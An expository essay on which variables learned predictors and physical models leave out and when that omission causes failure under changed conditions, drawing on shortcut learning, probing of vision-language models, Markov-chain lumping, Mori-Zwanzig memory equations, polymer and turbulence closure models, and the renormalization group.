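# Which variables a learned predictor ignores, and how to find the omissions that make it fail

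## What it means for a predictor to ignore a variable

A predictor is a rule that uses some facts about a case to forecast something else. Weather models, credit scores and neural networks that read X-rays are all predictors. A learned predictor gets its rule from a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the predictor until its forecasts fit past cases, called the training data. However good the fit, the forecast depends on a small part of what someone could know about the case. Below, y is the outcome. The kept variables, z, are whatever the computation of the prediction depends on, and the dropped variables, u, are everything else that could be relevant to y.

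Dropping most variables is normal and often harmless. Kline and Palmer (2021) point out in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* that the laws of fluid dynamics need only a few parameters to describe the large-scale behaviour of many different fluids, regardless of exactly how the molecules are arranged. Physicists call this replacement of a detailed description with fewer variables, each summarising many details, coarse-graining. Other omissions do harm, but often only once conditions stop resembling the training data, when the predictor becomes inaccurate while remaining confident.

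### Where a variable gets lost

The simplest case is a variable that nobody recorded. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) list limits on data collection, privacy constraints and measurement error as the usual reasons. One of their datasets is used to predict which households receive food stamps. It describes the households but omits each state's economic policies, which may influence both household income and who gets the stamps. (They got this candidate by asking GPT-4o for possible hidden causes, so it is plausible but not established.) In a small simulation of theirs, the outcome rises with the input within every group, but a regression on the input alone, fitted to all the groups together, gives a falling line because a hidden variable differs from group to group. Tables of records seem especially prone to missing variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time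 Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) notes that the relationship between recorded inputs and outcomes often changes in such tables, and attributes this to missing variables and hidden common causes. It contrasts tables with photographs, which people label consistently from one image to the next.

A model can also lose a variable that is present in the data. A neural network turns its input into internal numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from them. If two inputs that differ in some variable produce the same numbers, no later step can distinguish them. *Unified Law for Visual Tasks (The Four Laws of Computer Vision)* (2026) gives the example of an encoder that turns two different joints into the same nearly empty image. Systems that join an image network to a language model can also lose detail in the layer that converts the image network's numbers into the language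 model's. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures this loss by training another network to reconstruct the original image numbers from the converted ones, patch by patch. Where the reconstruction fails, the layer has probably lost detail, although the reconstruction could also fail because the added network is weak.

Finally, the representation may hold the variable while the output does not use it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich and the same ostrich edited to have three legs, and asked for the number of legs. On 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images and text, answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated the old answer after the edit. Yet the model often held the right count internally, which Zhou and colleagues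 found by training probes, small models that read a given variable from a network's representation. In 49.8% of the cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. In a larger version of the model, the share was 62.5%.

The same thing happens with other variables. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found that a linear readout recovers the slant of a textured surface from a model's visual features, while the model answers with a few stock angles such as 0° and 45°. It also happens in text. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value on 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, against about 2% by chance. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, a limit that *What do your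 logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Showing that the output depends on that information takes a separate test.

The repair depends on where u was lost, because only an unrecorded variable calls for new data. Wherever it was lost, u has no influence on the forecast, and the same piece of probability theory covers every case.

### When leaving a variable out is safe

The probability of an outcome given only the kept variables is an average over the dropped ones:

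p(y|z) = Σᵤ p(y|z,u) p(u|z)

The first factor, p(y|z,u), is how the outcome depends on z and u together. The second, p(u|z), is how common each value of u is among cases with the same z. A model given only z learns the average of p(y|z,u) over u, weighted by p(u|z) in the training data.

Omitting a variable u is safe if either of two conditions holds. The first is that u adds nothing once z is known, meaning that p(y|z,u) is the same for every value of u, so the weights p(u|z) don't matter. The arrangement of molecules in a fluid is an example. The second is that p(u|z) stays the same as in training. An insurer that knows nothing about its customers' diets can still set decent prices if customers of a given age and weight keep eating as they did before.

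Both conditions assume that p(y|z,u) stays fixed. If it changes, recording u would not fix the old model. Changes in p(u|z) can also cancel out in the sum, so a predictor may, by luck, do no worse when a condition is violated. "Safe" here means no worse than in training. Omitting a variable can still reduce accuracy from the start, but that loss appears in the test results.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, write the same identity with an added label for the conditions, training or use. Between the two, p(y|z,u) stays fixed while p(u|z) changes. They illustrate the danger with a model that judges whether a review is favourable. In its training data, Amazon reviews are mostly positive, so the model treats the source as a sign of praise. Amazon reviews later turn mostly negative, and relying on the source then misleads the model.

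By Bayes' rule, p(u|z) is proportional to p(z|u) p(u), so it can change in two ways. The hidden variable u may start to affect the inputs z differently, as Yu and colleagues assume, or it may become more or less common. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) derives the second case for medical models. The disease and its appearance on the scan still depend on the unrecorded variable in the same way, and only the mix of patients differs, as it could after a move to another hospital. In general, that difference is enough to make the learned p(y|z) wrong.

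### A worked example

Suppose an outcome y always equals a binary cause u, but the predictor has only a binary cue z, which agrees with u in 95% of training cases whichever value z takes. The best forecast from z alone assigns 95% probability to y = z, and it is right 95% of the time. A common measure of loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This is 0.074 bits for each hit and 4.32 bits for each miss, so the average loss is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per case, compared with zero for a predictor with access to u.

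Now suppose the agreement falls to 50% while z takes each of its values as often as before. The predictor still gives 95%, but it is right only half the time, and its loss rises to 0.5 × 0.074 + 0.5 × 4.32 = 2.20 bits per case. Giving 50% every time would result in a loss of 1 bit per case. The trained predictor does worse than this when the agreement is below about 78%.

In the identity, p(u|z) has fallen from 0.95 to 0.5, while p(y|z,u) is unchanged because y still equals u. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal the change, because the distribution of z is the same as before. The stated confidence would not reveal it either, because it depends only on z.

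### Measuring what a representation keeps

Information theory puts numbers on all this. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(x;y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If the two values of u are equally common in the example, y has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the cue reduces this to 0.286 bits, so I(z;y) is 0.714 bits. By the data processing inequality, a representation computed from an input x never contains more information about y than x does.

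Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation z of an input x sufficient for y when I(z;y) = I(x;y), meaning that z keeps all the information x has about y. A sufficient representation is minimal when no other sufficient representation holds less information about x. Suppose the input now contains both the cue and the cause. A representation that keeps both holds 1.286 bits and is sufficient but not minimal. One that keeps only the cause holds 1 bit and is sufficient and minimal. One that keeps only the cue also holds 1 bit, but it provides only 0.714 bits about y, so it is not sufficient.

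They also define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but carries no information about y. The lighting in a photograph of a bird may be one. They prove that, apart from a small residual term, a sufficient representation is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal, so on their account a good representation discards some information about the input.

These definitions refer to one fixed distribution, in practice the training distribution. If the agreement in the example rises to 100%, the cue alone becomes sufficient and minimal, just as the cause is, and no quantity computed from the training data can distinguish them. If the agreement later breaks, the representation that keeps only the cause will still be perfect, but the one that keeps only the cue will be worthless.

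Exact minimal sufficient summaries are also rare. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions have none, and this is what led to a method that trades the two aims against each other. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, choose the representation that minimises

I(x;z) − β I(z;y)

The first term penalizes each bit that z keeps about the input x, and the second rewards each bit it keeps about the outcome y, with weight β. When β is zero, the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the representation becomes more detailed. Because z cannot hold more information about y than about x, keeping any information improves the objective only when β exceeds 1.

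The method requires someone to specify the target y, because the signal alone does not determine which information is relevant. Tishby and colleagues use the example of recorded speech. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but preserves all the information about the words. If the task is to identify the speaker, however, the transcript omits much of what is needed. Researchers dispute whether the bottleneck also describes how deep networks learn. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites the objection of Saxe and colleagues that the supporting results were particular to one experimental set-up. This dispute does not affect the definition of a good compression, but training may not find one.

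### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers had met this problem in practice long before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped the cases under one name. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions differ. It describes networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. The detector combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonable predictions without having learned much about pneumonia.

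Geirhos and colleagues give a toy case with the same structure as the worked example with 100% agreement. A network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always in the other two corners. It learns the positions, so it does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere. They note that nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature. Position was a shortcut feature, while shape was the core feature, meaning the one that still predicts the label when conditions change. It is a separate question why training so often settles on the shortcut even when the data favour the core feature.

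Larger and more general models still make shortcut errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 questions about real images in which a misleading feature, such as an umbrella carried in sunshine, had led GPT-4o to answer wrongly. All 15 models tested, current in early 2025, scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The low scores are partly due to selection, since GPT-4o had already failed every question. The set also does not show that shortcuts are frequent, because it came from 11,225 errors, of which 194 passed human review as shortcut errors.

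In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, with no correction for lucky guesses. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat the leading image-reading models on it, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Here z is the wording of the question and u is the X-ray. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model uses the images, though these results don't show how much a model uses an image when it has one.

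### Why some omission is unavoidable

Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of observed variables, however large, can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden causes create. They infer this from their analysis and don't prove it as a theorem, but it is hard to see how anyone would show that a list of variables was complete.

A predictor may ignore a variable in its training data because using it would require a more complicated rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest total description of the training data: the bits needed to state the rule, plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Stating a given rule takes a fixed number of bits, while correcting its errors takes more bits as the number of cases grows. Such a learner should therefore leave out a complicated feature until there are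 enough cases for it to save more bits in corrections than it adds to the rule. Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched between features as predicted on a partly artificial task with coloured handwritten digits.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the cause is present in the input but hard to extract, so that a rule using it takes 1,000 bits more to state than a rule using the cue. The rule using the cause saves 0.286 bits per case, so it makes the total description shorter only after about 3,500 cases. With fewer cases, the shortest description uses the cue and ignores the cause.

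## Checking that the kept variables predict their own future

A weather model forecasts tomorrow from today, then the day after from its own forecast of tomorrow, and so on. The kept variables in such a model must therefore predict their own next values as well as the outcome. They have closure if they can do this without the dropped variables. Without closure, the condition for safe omission may fail within a single run, because the mix of dropped values that accompanies a given kept value changes as the system evolves.

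### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states in regular steps, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and B, and an observer who can't tell 1 from 2 records both as A. Mathematicians call this lumping. At each step, the chain moves to B with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2.

The probability of moving from A to B then depends on the mix of states inside A. Across many copies of the system, if 90% of those in A are in state 1, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If only 10% are, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. A model that learned the probability from the first mix would underestimate it for the second by a factor of more than three, even though the individual states have the same transition probabilities in both cases.

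John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition under which lumping works, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. Write p(Yⱼ|x) for the total probability that the chain moves from state x into any state of the group Yⱼ. The merged chain is a Markov chain, whatever the starting mix, if and only if

p(Yⱼ|x) is the same for every x in Yᵢ, for every pair of groups Yᵢ and Yⱼ

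States in the same group may still lead to different members of the next group. In the example, the condition fails because 0.1 does not equal 0.5.

The failure shows up as dependence on history. If the copies in A start evenly split between states 1 and 2, and the chain never moves directly between those states, the chance of leaving A at the first step is 0.30. Copies in state 2 leave faster, so 64% of the remaining copies are in state 1, and the chance that a remaining copy leaves at the second step is 0.24. At the third step it is 0.19, and after ten steps it is close to 0.10. An observer who sees only A and B would find that the longer the system has been in A, the less likely it is to leave, because the time already spent there is evidence about the hidden state.

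A model can recover some of this by using the last k merged states instead of only the latest. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) gives an exact criterion for when k steps are enough. They are enough exactly when, given the last k merged states, also knowing the exact state at the start of that stretch does not reduce the uncertainty about the next merged state. In the example, with k = 1 and an even mix in A, knowing the exact state lowers the uncertainty by 0.147 bits for each step that starts in A. For some chains, the only groupings that meet the criterion are keeping every state separate and merging them all. Statistical tests for a missing variable look for the same dependence on history in recorded data.

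Lumping typically destroys the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024), but not always. One exception is the Ehrenfest urn model, which Chakraborty (2026) discusses in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*. Numbered balls sit in two urns, and at each step one ball picked at random changes urn. With 100 balls there are about 10³⁰ arrangements, but every arrangement with m balls in the first urn has the same chance, m/100, of losing one from it. The count m therefore predicts its own future as well as the full arrangement does, so 101 states are enough.

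The kept variables may predict their own future from some starting distributions but not from others. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes strong lumpability, where the merged chain is Markov from every starting distribution, from weak lumpability, where it is Markov from at least one. Suppose that B in the example always leads back to state 1. A chain that starts in state 1 then never visits state 2, so its merged version leaves A with a constant probability of 0.1. Test runs from state 1 would reveal no problem, however many there were, but a run that started in state 2 would leave A with probability 0.5.

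### The Mori-Zwanzig equation

In the 1960s the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out what dropped variables contribute to the motion of the kept ones in general. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive the result in full for linear systems, where a few lines of algebra also give it. Let x₁ be the block of kept variables and x₂ the block of dropped ones, with constant matrices A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁ and A₂₂ describing how each block drives itself and the other:

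dx₁/dt = A₁₁x₁ + A₁₂x₂

dx₂/dt = A₂₁x₁ + A₂₂x₂

Solve the equation for x₂ first, treating x₁ as a known input. The solution is whatever remains of the starting value x₂(0), plus the accumulated effect of all past values of x₁:

x₂(t) = exp(A₂₂t) x₂(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(A₂₂s) A₂₁ x₁(t−s) ds

Here exp(A₂₂s) is the matrix that carries x₂ forward by a time s when nothing else acts on it. Putting this solution into the equation for x₁ removes x₂(t):

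dx₁/dt = A₁₁x₁(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) x₁(t−s) ds + A₁₂ exp(A₂₂t) x₂(0)

with K(s) = A₁₂ exp(A₂₂s) A₂₁

The instantaneous term, A₁₁x₁(t), depends only on the present values of the kept variables. The integral is the memory term. The factors of its kernel K(s), read from right to left, describe how a past value of x₁ affects the dropped variables through A₂₁, how that effect evolves among them for a time s, and how it returns to x₁ through A₁₂. The last term, the noise, is determined by the initial values of the dropped variables, but it looks random to anyone who doesn't know them.

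The derivation is exact. When Wang and colleagues applied the equation to a chain of five damped oscillators, observing only three, it matched the full simulation to within numerical integration error. They point out that the equation still depends on the dropped variables, because K and the noise contain the matrices and starting value of the dropped block. An equation with the same three terms also holds for nonlinear systems, but the memory and noise terms then generally have no explicit formula.

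Their simplest example is a weight on a spring whose position x is kept and whose velocity is dropped. The current position alone doesn't determine how the position will change, because the weight may be moving in either direction. The memory kernel is −ω² for every s, where ω is the natural frequency, so the earliest position counts as much as the latest. Keeping the velocity as well removes the memory term.

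### Why a gap between time scales helps

In most systems where the dropped variables settle down, K(s) decays as they do. If they settle much faster than the kept variables change, x₁(t−s) is nearly equal to x₁(t) for every s at which K(s) matters, so it can come out of the integral. This leaves x₁(t) multiplied by the integral of K(s), which no longer depends on past values and simply corrects the instantaneous term.

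An example with one variable in each block shows how accurate the memoryless rule is. Suppose x₁ decays by itself at rate 1 and x₂ at rate 100, and the product of the two couplings is 50. The kernel is 50 exp(−100s), which integrates to 0.5, so the memoryless rule is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₁ = −0.5x₁. The exact long-run decay rate is 0.4975. If x₂ instead decays at rate 1 and the product of the couplings is 0.5, the kernel still integrates to 0.5 and the memoryless rule is unchanged, but the exact long-run rate is 0.29. Deleting the memory term without adding the 0.5x₁ correction would give a rate of 1 in both cases, which is wrong even when x₂ decays 100 times faster than x₁.

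The merged Markov chain behaves the same way. If we reduce the chance of leaving for B to 0.001 in state 1 and 0.005 in state 2, and half of the copies that stay in A switch to the other state at every step, the mix is even after one step, whatever it was before. The chance of leaving is 0.003 from then on. An average stay in A lasts about 333 steps, so one step with the wrong rate hardly matters.

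In a large system, the noise term usually persists as rapid jitter, which modellers replace with random kicks. Adding these kicks to a memoryless rule gives an ordinary Langevin equation. In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, a review of methods for molecular simulation, Weare and Dinner (2026) note that the evolution of a reduced set of variables, such as the distances between chosen pairs of atoms, generally depends on its history. They describe the ordinary Langevin equation as an approximation for when that memory is short. Other systems have no clear separation between fast and slow timescales. Brolly (2026) explains in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* that eddies in the large-scale turbulence of the atmosphere and oceans last long enough to couple the large scales a model resolves to the history of the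 small scales it does not.

### A polymer melt at rest and under flow

For nonlinear systems, the memory equation needs a rule for averaging over the dropped variables. A common choice is to average over their equilibrium distribution, given the kept variables. *On the Generalization Ability of Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics Models for Non-Equilibrium Processes* (Lyu and Lei, 2024) examines what happens when that distribution changes.

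Lyu and Lei simulated a polymer melt, a dense liquid of large chain-like molecules, with 300 branched molecules of 106 atoms each. The usual coarse-grained model keeps only the position and momentum of each molecule's centre of mass, so it has 3 position coordinates per molecule instead of 318. To make this model as accurate as possible, they used neural networks for both the forces between molecules and the memory term. At equilibrium it agreed well with the full simulation on two standard checks, the distribution of distances between molecules and how fast a molecule's velocity loses its correlation with earlier values.

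Then they pushed the liquid one way in half of the box and the opposite way in the other half. As the flow developed, the centre-of-mass model overestimated its velocity threefold and missed an oscillation that appeared in the full simulation. Flow deforms the molecules, which affects how the liquid responds, but a centre of mass contains no information about shape. The atoms now had a different distribution for the same centres of mass, so p(u|z) had changed.

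Lyu and Lei checked this explanation within the flow, where the shear (how steeply the velocity changes across the box) was close to zero at some heights and large at others. They found that the average force between two molecules at a given distance matched its equilibrium value where the shear was near zero but differed markedly where it was large. For given centres of mass, the spread of the atoms varied in the same pattern. They argue that better force or memory functions can't fix the error, because it comes from the choice of variables.

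Their remedy was to keep more variables, so that those left out would have nearly the same distribution in a flow as at rest. They could not optimise for this directly, because nobody can compute a distribution over so many coordinates, so they looked for slow variables instead. Each new variable is a weighted average of the atom positions in a molecule. Using data from a simulation under flow, an optimiser chose the weights so that the velocities of these averages stayed correlated with their own past for as long as possible. The motions left over should then be the fast ones, which have the best chance of settling back towards equilibrium.

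| Kept for each molecule | At equilibrium | While the flow develops | Viscosity as the shear rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of mass | Good agreement | Velocity three times too high | Almost constant, which is wrong |
| Three weighted averages | Good agreement | Much better, but the oscillation is too large | Almost constant, which is wrong |
| Four weighted averages | Good agreement | Good agreement | Good agreement |

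From the equilibrium column alone, there would have been no reason to prefer one model to another. The model with four averages also did well on a pattern of vortices, a flow that was not used to choose the weights. The other two models again overestimated the velocity there.

The check on the dropped variables was limited because it covered only the second moments of the atom positions (their variances and covariances). By that measure, three averages were already a large improvement on the centre of mass, yet they still gave the wrong viscosity. Lyu and Lei call their method for finding the variables somewhat empirical and warn against treating the four-variable model as correct for every flow. Choosing the weights also required non-equilibrium data, so a modeller has to know roughly what kind of disturbance to expect.

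### Learning a substitute for the dropped variables

Much of the work from 2026 leaves the kept variables as they are and trains a network to add the influence of the dropped ones. Modellers call the added term a closure model. Williams, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig-reduced models for multiscale systems*, tested two closure models using variables discovered by machine learning. One was based on the memory equation and the other on a generative network. Both substantially improved on the instantaneous term alone.

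How one trains a closure model matters a great deal when the system is chaotic. Brolly used 100 simulated years of a simplified atmosphere-ocean flow to train closure models that see only the current coarse state. Most earlier methods minimise the error of a single step, here two hours. Models trained that way became unstable before completing a 100-year run. Training on longer stretches cured the instability, but for models that give one definite answer it introduced another fault. The expected squared error of a forecast splits into three parts:

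expected squared error = (error of the average forecast)² + spread of the forecasts + a constant

Far enough ahead, the starting point no longer helps predict the flow, and the best forecast on average is the long-run average state. Any variation around that state adds to the error, so training a model on long forecasts favours flows that are too smooth.

Brolly's alternative feeds random numbers into the network, so that one coarse state can have many futures, and scores whole sets of forecasts with the energy score:

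S = E‖Y − y‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

Y and Y′ are two independent forecasts from the same start, and y is what happened. The subtracted term rewards forecasts for differing from each other, and on average the score is best only when they follow the true distribution. Brolly then measured the error in how energy was divided among length scales over 100 years, using the mean squared log-ratio to the true values. The error was 0.229 with no closure model, 0.056 with the best deterministic one and 0.0037 with the best random one.

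Brolly concludes that randomness and training over many steps are both essential, but *Data-driven Mori-Zwanzig modeling of Lagrangian particle dynamics in turbulent flows* (de Wit, Gabbana and colleagues, 2026) seems to show otherwise. Its model follows a particle drifting in turbulence, keeping only the particle's acceleration and the velocity gradient of the fluid around it. It drops the rest of the flow, which the full simulation computes on 1,024³ grid points. The model has memory terms but no noise term, and it was trained to minimise squared error over only five steps, which together span half of the flow's shortest time scale. Over long runs, the model's second moment of acceleration was within 2% of the true value, and its fourth moment, which is sensitive to extreme events, was within 14%.

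The two results are compatible. Brolly's proof concerns long-range forecasts, which de Wit and colleagues never trained on. Their model also receives more than 40 past steps, and a history that long may reveal much of what a random term would otherwise have to represent. When they trained a model of the same size without any history, it could not reproduce how the acceleration is correlated over time, and enlarging it made no appreciable difference.

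Keeping more variables and remembering more history are partly interchangeable. Freitas, de Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, modelled thousands of particles together, so that each particle's neighbours provide information about the surrounding flow. Without memory, the model strongly underestimated the probability of extreme accelerations. Adding five memory terms brought it close to the full simulation. They argue that a model of the whole flow would need no memory, a model of one particle needs a very long memory, and a model that includes neighbouring particles needs a memory of intermediate length.

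None of these three turbulence studies tests its model on a different kind of flow from the one used in training, which was the hard part of the polymer experiment. Brolly tested on another 100 years of the same flow, and both particle models faced the same kind of turbulence as in training. De Wit and colleagues started some runs from fluid almost at rest, and the right statistics emerged after about ten of the shortest time scales, but only the starting state was unfamiliar. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (2026) describes a random closure model as learning a distribution of the missing effects given the kept state, its history or other available information. A new kind of forcing can change that distribution, as the flow did in the polymer melt, and good results under the old forcing would not reveal the change.

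## Telling relevant from irrelevant variables by scale

Lyu and Lei learned which omissions mattered in a polymer melt by testing three sets of retained variables in a flow. For some systems, physicists can work this out beforehand with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly coarse-grains a system and tracks which details become more or less important.

### Block spins in a model magnet

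The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. It is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), with energy

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs, and J is positive, so aligned neighbours have lower energy. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(−H/T). Most spins align when the magnet is cold, but heat destroys this order above a critical temperature Tc. At Tc, the grid contains aligned patches of every size, so it looks statistically the same at any magnification.

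In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the grid into small blocks and replacing each block with a single spin, set for example to the value that most of its spins have. The block spins form a coarser magnet with its own energy function. Physicists find this function by adding up the probabilities of all the arrangements of the original spins that give the same block spins.

In a one-dimensional chain, the sum is easy if we drop every second spin instead of taking majorities. Write K for J/T. Summing over the two values of a dropped spin gives 2 cosh(2K) if its neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree. The kept spins therefore form another Ising chain, with coupling

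K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

Three steps from K = 1 give couplings of 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The coupling shrinks towards zero whatever its initial strength, so a long chain does not order at any temperature above zero. On a two-dimensional grid, the sum also produces couplings between more distant spins, so researchers have to approximate.

A fixed point is an energy function that a coarse-graining step leaves unchanged, such as K = 0 in the chain. The two-dimensional magnet has another, which it approaches when its temperature is exactly Tc. Near a fixed point, a step that enlarges the unit of length by a factor b multiplies each small deviation by b^y, where y depends on the kind of deviation. Deviations with positive y grow at each step and are called relevant, while those with negative y shrink and are called irrelevant. If b = 2, a deviation with y = 1 is 32 times larger after five steps, when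 each block covers 32 × 32 original spins. A deviation with y = −1 is 32 times smaller, so two deviations that started equal then differ by a factor of 1,024.

In the two-dimensional Ising model, the difference between the temperature and Tc has y = 1. This determines how the correlation length ξ, the distance over which spins remain correlated, grows near Tc. Each step with b = 2 halves ξ, measured in blocks, and doubles the temperature difference. A magnet half as far from Tc therefore has twice the correlation length. In general, ξ is proportional to |T − Tc|^(−ν), with ν = 1/y, so here ν = 1. An external magnetic field is more relevant, with y = 15/8, and grows about 660-fold in five steps.

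### Universality

Systems that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point, so they share exponents such as ν. Physicists say they belong to the same universality class. In *Certifying Learned Variables*, Freeborn (2026) lists the main features that define the class of the two-dimensional Ising model: two dimensions, order described by a single number with up-down symmetry, and short-range interactions at equilibrium. Some magnets, gases on a lattice and two-metal alloys belong to this class. Lattice geometry and weak couplings between slightly more distant spins don't change the class.

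This gives a principled reason to ignore detail. Once the relevant variables are known, the irrelevant ones add almost no information about behaviour at large distances, so leaving them out meets the first condition for safe omission. The theory also lets us identify these variables before testing a particular material.

Lattice geometry can be ignored when predicting large-scale behaviour near the transition, but not when predicting the transition temperature, Tc. With the same J, Tc is about 2.27J on a square lattice and 3.64J on a triangular one. Freeborn also notes that some changes take a system out of its universality class even when its dimension and symmetry stay the same. Interactions with a long enough range can do this, as can random magnetic fields frozen into the material.

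### Learning the coarse-graining from samples

To apply the theory, you still have to choose a rule for making blocks. Taking the majority spin in each block works for the Ising magnet, but in other systems the variables that matter at large scales look nothing like the original ones.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, trained a neural network to find the rule from sampled arrangements, without giving it the energy function. They divided the system into a small block v, a buffer around it, and the surroundings e beyond the buffer. The network compressed the block into a few coarse variables h and was trained to maximise the mutual information I(h;e). Without the buffer, the network could have scored well by recording the spins at the edge of the block, which correlate strongly with those just outside. With the buffer, most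 of the remaining information comes from long-range collective features.

For a block of 2 × 2 spins and one coarse variable, the network weighted the four spins equally, as in Kadanoff's construction. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then coarse-grained grids of 128 × 128 spins up to four times, relearning the rule at each step. They located Tc to within 1% and estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15 (the exact value is 1). The error bar is wide, but it excludes 0.5, the value given by mean-field theory, which replaces each spin's neighbours with an average.

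Most people would have guessed majority rule, so the dimer model is a harder test. A dimer covers an edge between two neighbouring grid points, and every point belongs to exactly one dimer. The large-scale theory of this model uses a smooth height field whose slopes behave like an electric field. The network learned patterns that measure this electric field, although nothing in its input resembled one. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of tightly coupled spins that had no connection to the dimers or to other pairs. The pairs formed a conspicuous pattern but carried no information about distant regions, and the network gave them zero weight.

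They compared these patterns with those learned by a similar network trained to reproduce the distribution of the data. That network's patterns were orthogonal to the ones that measure the electric field. An accurate model of a region can therefore miss what connects the region to the rest of the system.

Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are many variables, which limited the original method to small problems. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that is several orders of magnitude faster. A second network learns to distinguish matching pairs of h and e from mismatched ones, and its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information between h and e. Both networks train together to raise this bound.

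In *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), the same team applied the method to dimers that attract one another when parallel. In the cold phase, a block shared 2 bits with its surroundings, enough to identify which of four regular patterns covered the grid. In the warm phase, the shared information fell as a power of the buffer's thickness. They also measured the scaling dimension Δ of one learned variable, whose correlations fall with distance r as r^(−2Δ). At very high temperature, the fit gave Δ = 1.00037, against a theoretical value of 1. In two dimensions y = 2 − Δ, so the variables whose correlations fade most slowly are also the most relevant.

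### What Gordon and colleagues proved

These successes left open whether maximising information across a buffer finds the relevant variables in general. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) answered this for a broad class of systems. It applied the information bottleneck to a long cylinder at its critical point with short-range interactions, using the block as the input and the surroundings as the target. It proved that, for a long buffer, the best compression depends on the block only through the quantity with the lowest scaling dimension. Information theory and the renormalization group therefore identify the same variable as relevant.

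On a cylinder of circumference L, correlations carried by a quantity with scaling dimension Δ shrink by a factor of exp(−2πΔℓ/L) along a buffer of length ℓ. For the Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the local energy. If the buffer is twice as long as the circumference, the factor is 0.21 for the magnetisation and 0.0000035 for the energy. The magnetisation's correlations are about 60,000 times stronger, so a compression penalised for every bit it uses keeps the magnetisation first.

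The compression keeps nothing until β, the weight on information about the target, reaches about exp(4πΔℓ/L), which is 23 in this example. Gordon and colleagues checked this prediction numerically on a critical Ising cylinder only three spins around. The compression began to keep information at the β they had calculated, and it kept the magnetisation at the block's edge.

The proof does not cover systems away from equilibrium. Gökmen and colleagues tried their algorithm on one such system, in which particles clump together and break apart, and it located the transition correctly. They say there is still no formal understanding of such cases.

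### Why prediction does not certify a variable

A learned variable can predict well in every case anyone has checked and still be a proxy for something else. On Freeborn's account, treating a variable as part of a system's physics is justified only if its relation to its target survives every change that the relevant theory classes as irrelevant. If one such change breaks the relation, the variable is a proxy. A variable is certified when there is good reason to expect the relation to hold under all such changes.

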